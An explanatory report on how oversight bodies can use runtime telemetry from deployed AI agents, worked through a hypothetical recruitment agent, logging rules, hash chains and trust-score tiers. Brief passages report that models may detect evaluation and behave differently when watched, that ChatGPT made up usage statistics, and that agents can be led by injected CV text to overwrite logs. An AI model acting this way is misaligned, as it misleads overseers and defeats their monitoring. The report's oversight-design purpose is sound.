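# How oversight bodies can use runtime monitoring data from deployed AI systems

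## What runtime monitoring data is and how oversight uses it

Runtime monitoring data, or telemetry, consists of records that an AI system produces automatically while it is in use. They cover the system's inputs and outputs, the outside tools it called, any errors, and when a person overrode it. Engineers have long collected such records to keep software running. The records now also matter to managers, auditors and public authorities, who have to find out whether a system in use is harming anyone and can do little about it unless they receive the records.

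Most of the vocabulary of runtime monitoring comes from software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from a project that develops open-source monitoring tools, defines a log as a time-stamped message from a component of a system. A single entry rarely carries much context. It may show that an email went out at 09:14, but not why. A trace supplies the context by linking the entries for one task, from the request that started it to the result. Ordinary entries leave out a good deal about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework for agents, would therefore have developers log the agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls and confidence scores as well as the outcomes.

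The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. "Oversight body" is a looser term for any person, committee, auditor or authority whose job is to review a system and who can require a response. This can include a company's own review committee, but not a researcher who finds a fault and has no power to make anyone respond.

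### One rejected application

In a hypothetical example, one provider sells a recruitment agent to 400 employers. The agent takes 100,000 actions a day, an average of 250 per employer. Its possible actions include rejecting applicants.

A nurse applies for a job at a hospital that uses the agent. The agent uses a tool to extract her qualifications from her CV, then sends them to a language model hosted by a third company. The model returns a match score of 41 out of 100. The hospital's cut-off is 50, so the agent emails her a rejection, nine seconds after she applied. The extraction tool had failed to recognise her foreign diploma, so the model scored her as if she had no nursing degree.

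What each party can see of this depends on contracts and on how the provider built the product. A plausible arrangement looks like this:

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The rejection, and perhaps a notice that the hospital uses AI | The score, the cut-off, the misread diploma |
| Hospital (deployer) | Her CV, the score, the rejection | The extraction step, unless the product displays it; anything at the other 399 employers |
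| Provider of the agent | The full trace, and similar traces from all 400 employers if contracts allow | Whether she would have been a good hire |
| Host of the language model | The text that went into the model and the score that came out | The original CV, the cut-off, the rejection |
| Public authority | Nothing, until somebody reports the case or the authority asks | Everything in the trace |

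Information is similarly divided in the real supply chain. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) distinguish hosts, application providers, users and affected people, and point out that even the companies hold only partial information. Confidentiality limits access further. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that model hosts also process usage data, but their customers often expect them not to look at it.

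The law alone does not close these gaps. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs are on the provider's servers, the hospital may have little to keep. The hospital must also tell the nurse that the system is being used on her, but that notice would not tell her about the diploma. These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and late national governance frameworks among the difficulties that led to the change.

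Scale makes the split worse. Suppose the diploma fault affects one action in 1,000. Across all customers that is 100 cases a day, enough for the provider to notice a pattern if it looks. Any one employer would have only one case every four days, and a recruiter who noticed it would probably take it for an oddity. The nurse, though, may meet the same fault at every hospital that uses the product. Stein and colleagues raise this possibility for CV screening in general. They say the risk of discrimination becomes correlated across companies when many of them rely on a few systems.

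### The oversight loop

The stored trace helps the nurse only if somebody uses it to reach a remedy. This takes five steps, which together form the oversight loop.

1. Recording. The system writes an entry for each step of the task. If the provider never logs what the extraction tool took from the CV, nobody can find the fault later from the trace alone.
2. Interpreting. Software or an analyst turns many entries into a risk signal, a measurement that indicates possible harm or rule-breaking. Here it might be a rejection rate for applicants with foreign diplomas that is twice the rate for everyone else. Some designs also compute a trust score, a number that widens or narrows what the agent may do.
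3. Reviewing. A person decides what the signal means. The higher rate could have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer opens a sample of traces and compares them with the original CVs.
4. Acting. Someone with the power to do so orders a response. The provider repairs the tool, employers suspend automatic rejections in the meantime, and recruiters reopen the affected applications.
5. Checking. Some weeks later the reviewer looks at whether the gap has closed and whether the nurse got her second reading.

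The loop can stall at any of these points, and the step from interpreting to reviewing looks especially fragile because an alert can appear on a screen that nobody is assigned to watch. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) proposes that every alert have a named owner and an escalation path, so that an anomaly leads to an investigation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers a test that is harder to pass with paperwork alone: governance counts only if it changes what a particular action may do, what evidence remains, who can stop the action and who must repair the damage. The hospital would fail this test because, although it may well have put a recruiter in charge of the agent, the recruiter had no chance to step in during those nine seconds.

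In these passages, both papers argue from how organisations work and do not test their proposals on deployed systems. Stein and colleagues cite healthcare research that offers some support. It found that incident reporting worked best when hospitals connected it to standard corrective actions, roughly as the later steps of the loop require.

### Blocking, internal monitoring and institutional oversight

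People use the word "monitoring" for activities that differ a great deal in who decides and how quickly.

In automatic blocking, software checks a pending action against a rule and stops it if it breaks the rule, without waiting for a human decision. For example, the provider could bar the agent from rejecting anyone whose CV the extraction tool reports as unreadable. Such a rule is a hard gate, meaning that the agent must meet it regardless of its other measurements. Gates are fast and can prevent harm that a reviewer could only discover afterwards, but they catch only problems that somebody anticipated. The nurse's CV produced no error message, so this rule would not have blocked the rejection.

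Some uses of monitoring data fall between a gate and a report that someone reads next month. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a design in which, unlike in tools for analysis after the fact, telemetry triggers enforcement, and the response escalates by degrees rather than being limited to continuing or halting. For the recruitment agent, a mild response might be to hold a doubtful rejection until a recruiter has looked at it.

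In internal monitoring, the provider's or deployer's own staff watch the signals and investigate the unusual ones. They can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for, and they usually have the best access to the traces. But they also work for the organisation that bad news would harm. The provider's analysts could find and repair the diploma fault without telling the 400 employers, and then no one would reopen the nurse's application.

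Institutional oversight requires someone with review authority, which is the recognised power to examine a signal, decide what it means and order a response, even if the team running the system disagrees. Regulators have this power, and an internal committee may have it too if its mandate is real. Outside bodies tend to see the least data, and to see it late. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), periodic reports are generally enough to meet providers' duties under the AI Act to update their risk assessments and documentation, but such reports may not let a regulator follow what agents are doing. The paper favours continuing visibility into how agents behave in practice, but concedes that better legal drafting would not be enough, since regulators also need staff, money and technical infrastructure. This seems right, because an authority with a live feed of 100,000 actions a day and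 two people to read it would be hardly better off than one with an annual report.

### Why testing before release is not enough

A provider might reply that it tested the agent thoroughly before selling it. Such testing is valuable, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges, but the report also explains why good results may not last. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

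One reason is that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a CV that passed in the test may fail later. Another is that laboratory conditions leave out most of what real users do. The provider may have tested on tidy CVs from its home country, while the hospital recruits from thirty countries. Stein and colleagues note that connecting a model to new tools can also extend what it does in ways that are hard to predict.

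Updates can also make test results out of date. Participants in NIST's workshops described the strain of keeping up with rapid releases from vendors, whose new features need to be checked against policy before anyone switches them on. If the company behind the language model replaces it overnight, 400 employers will be using a somewhat different recruitment agent the next morning, and the earlier tests will have been run on the old version.

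The last reason is that researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Rao and colleagues treat this as grounds to suspect that such models operate differently in deployment, though it doesn't show that they do. Some of the research they review also warns that a system might change its behaviour when it can tell that someone is monitoring it, so telemetry doesn't necessarily show what the system would do unobserved.

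*Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform built on telemetry, goes further than NIST. It argues that no benchmark before release can assure good behaviour afterwards, and that software should turn telemetry into machine-readable evidence of compliance. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second needs care because the nurse's trace would look compliant. Every step ran, no rule fired, and the score was below the cut-off, but there was no independent record that her diploma was valid. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of such reference data as a separate barrier, since after deployment it is often late, expensive or unavailable.

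### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest collection of practitioners' difficulties among these sources. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250, and its acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off of June 2025.

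Out of this material came six categories of monitoring. For the recruitment agent they would mean roughly the following:

- Functionality: does it still read CVs and match them to jobs correctly?
- Operational: does the service stay up across all its servers?
- Human factors: do recruiters understand the scores, and how do they respond to them?
- Security: can an applicant manipulate the result with hidden text in a CV?
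- Compliance: do the provider and the employers keep to the law and to the terms of use?
- Large-scale impacts: is the agent shutting some group out of an occupation?

The diploma fault starts in the first category and ends in the last, and the authors accept that their categories overlap.

Attendees repeatedly mentioned the lack of standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said, and others did not know what their organisation planned to do after detecting an anomaly. This is partly because the right measurements depend on how a system is used, which makes a common standard hard to write. For example, a rejection rate is meaningful for a recruitment tool but not for a coding assistant.

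Information sharing was poor in several ways. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer tells them. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and legal exposure. Some obstacles are legitimate, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. People who wanted to report a problem were unsure where to send it. Attendees also complained that the record of known incidents depends heavily on press coverage.

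Attendees did not settle who was responsible for what. They asked who should monitor, who should repair what goes wrong, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One asked why anybody should trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

All of this evidence comes from testimony. Rao and colleagues say their main contribution is documenting challenges and experts' views, and they do not measure how common any of the problems is. They count the statements in each category, and human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. But these counts reflect who attended and what the moderators asked, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of deployers lack a plan for anomalies.

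For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for published information on 30 prominent agents and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. A blank field doesn't necessarily mean that a developer does nothing, since a company with excellent internal logs but no public documentation would score the same as one with neither. The index also excludes products built for a single domain, such as recruitment agents.

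## Recording what a system does and deciding who may see it

Long before anyone complains about the nurse's rejection, the provider's engineers decide which actions to record, what to store about them and how long to keep it. Those decisions determine much of what a reviewer can learn about the rejection. A fuller record makes the mistake easier to find, but it also leaves more people's employment histories on a server for longer.

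### A record of one rejection

A usable record of the nurse's case might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and employer | Trace 7F31, employer 212 | Which entries belong together and whose applicant she was |
| Time | CV received 09:14:07, rejection sent 09:14:16 | The order of events, and that nobody had time to step in |
| System versions | Agent 3.2, extraction tool 1.8, language model of 4 May | Which software produced the result, and who else it processed |
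| Rule version | Rule set 12: reject below 50 | Which cut-off applied that morning |
| Input reference | Link to the CV in the hospital's database, plus a code computed from the file | Whether the reviewer is looking at the same CV that the agent processed |
| Tools called | Extraction: no nursing degree found. Scoring: 41. Email: sent | At which step the error came in |
| Output | Rejection, template 3 | What the hospital told the nurse |
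| Human override | None; no recruiter saw the case | Whether a person intervened or could have |

The version fields let a reviewer who receives one complaint find other applicants who may have been affected. If the complaint involves version 1.8 of the extraction tool, the reviewer can look up every foreign-trained applicant that version has processed, and run some of their CVs through version 1.7 to see whether the update caused the fault. The rule version needs a separate field because an employer may be able to change the cut-off without changing the software. Raising the cut-off from 40 to 50, for example, would fail an applicant who scored 41.

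"No nursing degree found" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the CV lists no degree or that the tool missed one. Storing the lines of the CV that the tool could not classify would show which. "None" under human override is also ambiguous. It could mean that a recruiter looked at the case and agreed with the agent, or that no recruiter ever saw it, so the sample record distinguishes the two. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends that deployers also document the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next. It does not consider an organisational chart sufficient evidence of any of these.

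Other fields may also be worth recording. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, a blog post on the regulatory uses of monitoring data, mentions logs of which safety filters a conversation triggered and what the filters then did. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, wants every risk estimate to come with a range. A range would be useful for match scores too. If the agent had recorded the nurse's 41 as "between 38 and 44", the whole range would fall below the cut-off, and the rejection would look secure given what the model received. A range of 20 to 65 would include the cut-off and give the hospital a reason to hold the email. Neither range would reveal the missing diploma, because the scoring model never received it.

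### How much to log

Recording every step a system takes is the simplest policy, but *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that it quickly becomes impractical. Its example is a bank whose agents verify applicants' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. To log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents for every applicant, the bank would have to pay to store and process all that data, and some of it is held by other companies that do not share it.

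They give no storage figures, and for a product like the recruitment agent the problem may be smaller than they suggest. If a full trace takes up 50 kilobytes, 100,000 actions a day would produce 5 gigabytes of records daily, or a little over 900 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Searching, protecting and reading the records would probably cost far more than the drive. Agents that work for hours and exchange thousands of messages would produce larger traces, and the bank's agents may be closer to that.

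The alternatives are to keep a random sample or keep full records only where the stakes are high. For the table, we assume that the agent rejects 20,000 applicants a day and that all 100 daily diploma errors end in a rejection.

| Policy | Full traces kept per day | Diploma errors among them | Chance that the nurse's trace survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 100,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Random sample of 1% | 1,000 | 1 on average | 1% |
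| Log all rejections | 20,000 | 100 | 100% |

Sampling works well in computer networks. Srikumar and Nguyen point to NetFlow, a protocol with which engineers may log only one packet in every thousand. That is enough because the engineers are looking for patterns in traffic and don't need to review how any individual packet was handled. A sample of the recruitment agent's work could likewise show roughly how often it rejects foreign-trained applicants, but for 99 out of 100 misjudged nurses there would be no trace with which to reopen the case. Sampling is even less useful for a single employer. The hospital would keep two or three traces a day and capture a diploma error about once every 400 days.

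Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of logging to the risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They complain that the choice currently depends on engineering budgets. Their approach is weak because somebody has to know in advance where the risk is. If the provider decided that only borderline cases mattered and kept full traces only for scores between 45 and 55, it would discard the full trace for the nurse's score of 41.

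A layered policy reduces this danger. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the computing overhead of the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. The recruitment provider could similarly keep a brief entry for every action (time, versions, output), a full trace for every rejection, and a random sample of full traces from everything else. The sample is meant to catch harms that nobody anticipated when drawing up the risk categories.

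### Formats and standards

With 400 employers and several software suppliers involved, a reviewer also needs the records in a common format. OpenTelemetry gives developers standard tools for producing traces and a standard way to transmit them. A trace consists of spans, each covering one unit of work. In the nurse's case, the extraction, the scoring and the email would each be a span, with a start time, a duration and a set of labelled details. Agent frameworks otherwise produce very different logs, as *Traccia* notes, so agreed labels for details such as the prompt or the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) help auditors combine them.

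OpenTelemetry has no rules for which events a provider must record, how long to keep them, who may read them or how to judge whether a rejection was fair. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents a commercial developer's open-source governance tool that takes in OpenTelemetry spans. The tool has to sort the spans into kinds of evidence, rejoin spans from one task that arrived in separate batches, and reconcile names, because an agent would look like two if a customer registered it under one name and the running software reported it under another. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that also specifies the content of a trace, including which model and tools the agent used and what data it accessed, and that covers access and retention from the start.

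Formal standards for logging are on their way but unfinished. There are two main texts:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and in September a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still gave that status.
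- prEN 18229-1 is the European one and forms the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, submitted it for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains why there are two standards. Under a 1991 cooperation agreement, the international body does the technical work, and the European body builds on it and connects it to EU law. That connection matters commercially because once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Neither text can currently give the recruitment provider that presumption. A separate draft covers human oversight, and its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026.

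The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. This would cover a case where the tool extracts no nursing qualification from a nursing application. Providers would have to keep reassessing which events to log. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, they would have to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

However, the draft defines traceability narrowly. In the context of the AI Act, it means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The agent that rejected the nurse may have passed both tests. If version 1.8 of the tool already had the diploma fault when it went on sale, the system matched the version on the market despite the fault.

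### What the AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act deal with logs, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives a practical reading of them. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so the product itself must be able to keep logs, and staff cannot meet the requirement by filling in forms. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help deployers monitor its operation. The Act does not prescribe a format or a list of fields for a product like this one. The provider could perhaps argue that a log without the extraction step serves these purposes well enough, and a regulator would have to show why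 it does not.

Article 13 requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. For the hospital, this might be a page explaining that "no nursing degree found" means the tool did not manage to read one, although the applicant may have submitted it.

Articles 19 and 26 concern retention. Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for providers that Article 26 sets for deployers, with much the same condition. Providers must keep automatic logs "when under their control", in the wording that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. So the duty follows the data:

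- If the agent runs on the hospital's own servers, the hospital keeps the logs.
- If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider keeps them.
- If some entries exist only on the servers of the language model's host, it is possible that neither of them has control. Help Net Security notes that companies supplying general-purpose models have separate obligations and do not take on the high-risk ones merely because a customer builds a recruitment tool. The provider can avoid this gap by copying the model's input and output into its own trace.

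A hospital without logs still has monitoring and reporting duties, but they are hard to perform. Under the text the European Commission publishes, deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use. A hospital that receives only a list of scores can hardly judge whether there is such a risk. It would be wise to negotiate access before signing, including a right to export traces, a fixed retention period and a warning before the provider deletes anything. IAPP expects proof of log retention to be one of the gaps at smaller deployers. Successfully retrieving a five-month-old trace in a test would be better proof than a contract clause.

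Six months is also rather short for this kind of harm. Suppose the hospital rejects the nurse in January and a trade union notices in September that foreign-trained nurses rarely get interviews. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted her trace in July. The Act does require a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which could be longer, but other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence and may require earlier deletion. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

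The EU has postponed these duties, so the August 2026 date that Help Net Security gives is out of date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, records a 16-month delay for Annex III uses, to December 2027. The Commission's page still has the wording from before the amendment, so anyone drafting a contract should check each article against *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked the changes.

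### Showing that nobody has altered the log

Even if the provider keeps the nurse's trace and hands it to a regulator six months later, the regulator has no obvious way to tell whether anyone has edited it. Help Net Security points out that whoever controls the machine holding an ordinary application log could change an entry without leaving a sign. Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs, but a log that someone could have changed unnoticed is weak evidence.

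A common remedy is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and any change to the data gives, in practice, a different one. In a chain, the software computes each code from the new entry and the previous code. Real systems often use a method called SHA-256, which is too laborious to do by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 123.

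| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nursing degrees found | 0 | 7 × 123 + 0 = 861 | 861 |
| 2. Match score | 41 | 7 × 861 + 41 = 6,068 | 068 |
| 3. Rejection sent (1 = yes) | 1 | 7 × 68 + 1 = 477 | 477 |

Suppose an employee of the provider changes the first entry from 0 to 1 to hide the fault, as if the tool had found the degree. The regulator repeats the calculation and gets 862, which doesn't match the stored 861. If the employee replaces the first code as well, the mismatch moves to the second entry, where the regulator now gets 075 and the log has 068. To remove every mismatch, the employee has to recompute the whole chain, which would then end in 526.

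Anyone with full control of the log can take that final step, and the resulting log would look consistent. The regulator can detect the change only if someone else already holds the original last code. The provider could send that code to an outside party every evening. It is three digits long in the toy example and 64 characters with SHA-256, and it reveals nothing useful about the applicants. At a later inspection, the altered log's last code, 526, would not match the 477 on file.

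Sirkkavaara claims that hash chains make tampering evident without a trusted third party. This holds only if whoever changes the entries cannot rebuild the chain, and the log's operator can. Quadri's design adds a secret key, without which nobody can compute valid codes. But the design assumes that the operator, who holds the key, can be trusted, even though the paper's list of threats includes a compromised operator who modifies old records. Quadri accepts that the operator does the verifying in the first version and presents outside attestation as a later upgrade, which is the important part for a regulator investigating the operator.

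A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent had logged only the score and the rejection. The codes would have been 902 and 315, every check would succeed, and the regulator would see no sign of the extraction step. A chain doesn't make an entry true, either. The entry "Nursing degrees found: 0" passes every check even though it is wrong.

To find omissions, a reviewer needs a second source to compare with the log. The hospital's email server keeps its own count of rejections, and the language model's host bills the provider for each call. If the email server sent 20,000 rejections in a day and the agent's log contains 19,940, somebody should look for the other 60. The CEN draft's broad definition of an event also helps, because a system that logs the absence of an expected step leaves a record that the reviewer can find.

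Logging works better if it runs outside the system it monitors. An agent with permission to write files might overwrite its own log, either through a fault or because an attacker planted instructions in a CV. If the agent crashes, its last log entries could also be lost. Help Net Security recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the receipt where the agent cannot reach it. The advice comes from a developer who is building a product that does this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

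In the recruitment example, the agent could send all its tool calls through a separate gateway that records each request and answer before passing it on. The gateway would not record any reasoning the agent does between calls, so the provider would still want the agent's own log entries.

Asking a system about itself does not replace recording what it does or deciding who may see the records. *OpenAI's Telemetry* describes asking ChatGPT for statistics on the author's use of it. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer that included 24 active days, but a count from the exported conversation data gave 29, and most of the other statistics differed too. The paper concludes that ChatGPT probably had no access to its telemetry and had made up at least some of the figures.

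### Giving outsiders access

Even a complete, well-protected log is useless to outsiders who cannot see it. Providers can give them access in several ways, each suited to a different question.

Handing over raw records lets a reviewer run any check, including comparing the nurse's CV with the trace and seeing that the CV lists the diploma. It also exposes the records of thousands of applicants who have not complained. This seems reasonable for a specific investigation, and public authorities can legally demand logs in some cases, but it would be a poor routine arrangement.

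Redacted samples expose less, because the provider removes names and addresses and passes on only, say, 500 traces. But the details that identify people are often the ones the reviewer needs. A foreign nursing school and a year of graduation might identify someone in a small town, yet a reviewer who cannot see where applicants trained will not find the diploma fault. A provider that picks the traces could also leave out those that show problems, so the reviewer should choose them at random from a complete list of trace numbers.

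Aggregates are counts and summaries with no individual records. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) produces them so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small. Analysts browse the remaining groups. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although the individual conversations looked harmless.

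A tool like Clio could partly help with the recruitment agent. The 100 misread diplomas a day across all 400 employers would easily form a group large enough to keep, but those at a single hospital would be too few. The software also groups traces by what their summaries mention, so if the summary of the nurse's trace is "applicant lacked a nursing degree", it will put her with applicants who really did lack one. Clio is also a company's tool for examining its own product, so outsiders learn only what Anthropic chooses to publish.

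In a related arrangement, KYA keeps raw prompts and answers with the customer and lets only aggregated data leave the organisation. If the hospital used it, the provider would receive rejection rates but no CVs. The nurse would gain some privacy, but the provider's engineers would find it harder to learn why the rates were odd.

In a secure room, which can be a physical room or a restricted computer system, a reviewer analyzes the full records, and only checked results leave. *OpenAI's Telemetry* proposes a similar arrangement for regulators, in which a company would offer part of its telemetry through a secure connection with limited visibility. Such access would let an auditor compare rejection rates by country of training and then open twenty suspicious traces. If the provider runs the room, though, it could watch which searches the auditor makes, and the auditor would have to trust that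 the room contains all the records.

A neutral data holder avoids some of that dependence. This is an independent organisation that collects records from many companies and decides, under published rules, who may analyse them. It could notice that three competing recruitment agents make the same mistake because they use the same extraction tool, a pattern no single provider could see. It would also be expensive and attractive to hackers, and it would need a solid legal basis for holding so much personal data.

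For the recruitment agent, an oversight body might sensibly use aggregates for routine monitoring and examine records in a secure room when the aggregates look wrong. Raw records would leave the company only in a formal investigation. Having a neutral party hold the data makes more sense for a whole industry than for one product.

### Privacy, worker surveillance and trade secrets

People who object to this kind of record-keeping have good reasons, and better access rules answer only some of them.

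Applicants may object that the provider stores information about everyone to help the few whom the agent treats wrongly. CVs can reveal health problems, family circumstances and political activity, and any store of them can leak. But a log need not contain the CV. The sample record has only a link to it and a code computed from the file. The hospital can delete the CV on its usual schedule, after which the link will not work, but the nurse may still have her own copy. If she produces the identical file, its code will match the one in the log, and a reviewer can see what the tool should have found. This only partly answers the objection, because the extracted qualifications and the score are also personal data, and an applicant who has edited or lost the file can no longer use the code to prove what they submitted.

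The objection from workers deserves more attention. Records of human overrides also show how many cases each recruiter opened, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the agent. A manager could use these figures to rank staff, and recruiters who know this may approve the agent's decisions quickly to keep their numbers up, which would defeat the purpose of having them review those decisions. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this requirement does not give workers the right to refuse.

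Oversight bodies need to know whether a qualified person reviewed a case, so dropping the field would remove information they need. It is better to record a code in place of the recruiter's name, give the key to someone outside the recruiter's line of management, and agree in writing that nobody will use the data for performance reviews. When an investigation needs the named reviewer that IAPP asks for, the key holder can identify them. Whether workers can rely on the written promise depends on how strong their representatives are.

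Remy Wehrung raised a broader version of this worry in a reply to Sirkkavaara's post, warning that requiring supervision of every step would create a system of permanent suspicion. Wehrung pointed out that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction in real time and send a small fraction to a person. The comparison is fair, but it only supports recording what the agent does, not everything that the people around it do.

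Companies object that traces reveal trade secrets, which is partly plausible. A competitor with a few thousand full traces could work out the provider's prompts, scoring rules and choice of suppliers. *OpenAI's Telemetry* argues that the data is valuable because the measurements a company tracks show what it is really trying to optimise. Companies would prefer to keep that private, so no access scheme can completely satisfy both them and oversight bodies.

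The most convincing reply is that confidential data can still be shown to a carefully chosen audience. An auditor working in a secure room under a duty of secrecy can test whether the agent treats foreign diplomas properly without taking copies of the prompt or the scoring rules. Much of what the auditor needs, such as the rejection rate by country of training, is hardly a trade secret. Wehrung adds that the monitoring tools should also be open to inspection, preferably as open-source software, because otherwise a deployer would have to prove its compliance using a system it is not allowed to verify.

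## Turning records into trust scores and risk signals

Even an auditor with full access to the recruitment agent's records could not read 100,000 actions a day, so software has to condense them into risk signals and trust scores. A person interprets a risk signal before acting on it, but software can use a trust score to change the agent's permissions before anyone has looked at the underlying records.

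### Amazon's graduated autonomy

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published one of the more detailed designs. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* criticizes most teams for giving an agent either full or read-only access. In its alternative, agents gain permissions through reliable work and lose them when their performance drops. It is a vendor's guide to building such a system with its own products, and it reports no results from the field.

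The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. The score has five parts:

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether results match the expected outcome | Did it extract the right qualifications? |
| Safety | 20% | Whether the agent keeps to its limits and permitted tools | Did it open only this applicant's file? |
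| Consistency | 20% | Whether its use of tools stays predictable | Does it still extract before it scores? |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasons before acting and follows the guardrails | Did it record a reason before rejecting? |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoids retries and waste | Did it read the CV at the first attempt? |

The total places the agent in one of four tiers. The last column is our translation to recruitment.

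| Tier | Score | Permissions | For the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only | Reads CVs, changes nothing |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Can also write; a human approves high-risk actions | Saves match scores; a recruiter approves each rejection |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Executes and modifies; software flags anomalies for review | Sends rejections; a recruiter sees the odd ones |
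| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access, with an audit only afterwards | Sends all rejections |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions, so entering T4 requires a score of at least 96. It moves down as soon as its score drops below its tier. The 5-point margin stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. An agent also moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or if the software detects an injection (instructions an attacker has planted in the input).

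*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar asymmetry. An agent needs several consecutive readings above a boundary plus a margin before it gains authority, but a sharp drop restricts it at once. This makes sense when wrongly granting a permission does more harm than delaying one.

AWS enforces the tiers outside the agent. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call and doesn't list the tools that the current tier forbids. If one agent passes a task to another, the lower of their two tiers applies. In an emergency, staff can block all calls with a single policy.

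Someone also has to decide what counts as one agent, because that changes how much time a fifty-action window covers. At the hospital, the window covers about a fifth of a day's work. If the provider scored all 400 installations together, it would cover about 43 seconds.

### When operators reject 30% of actions

In AWS's design, the rate at which operators reject the agent's proposed actions sets a ceiling on its safety score. If recruiters reject 30% of the proposals, safety cannot exceed 70. Suppose that it is exactly 70 and the other four dimensions stay at 100:

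0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 94

An agent already in T4 stays there with 94 points because its score is above 91, although 94 would not be enough to enter. It keeps full access even though recruiters turn down almost a third of what it proposes. If the other dimensions stayed perfect, recruiters would have to turn down more than 45% before the total fell below 91. Even a safety score of zero would leave the total at 80 and the agent in T3, where it can send rejections.

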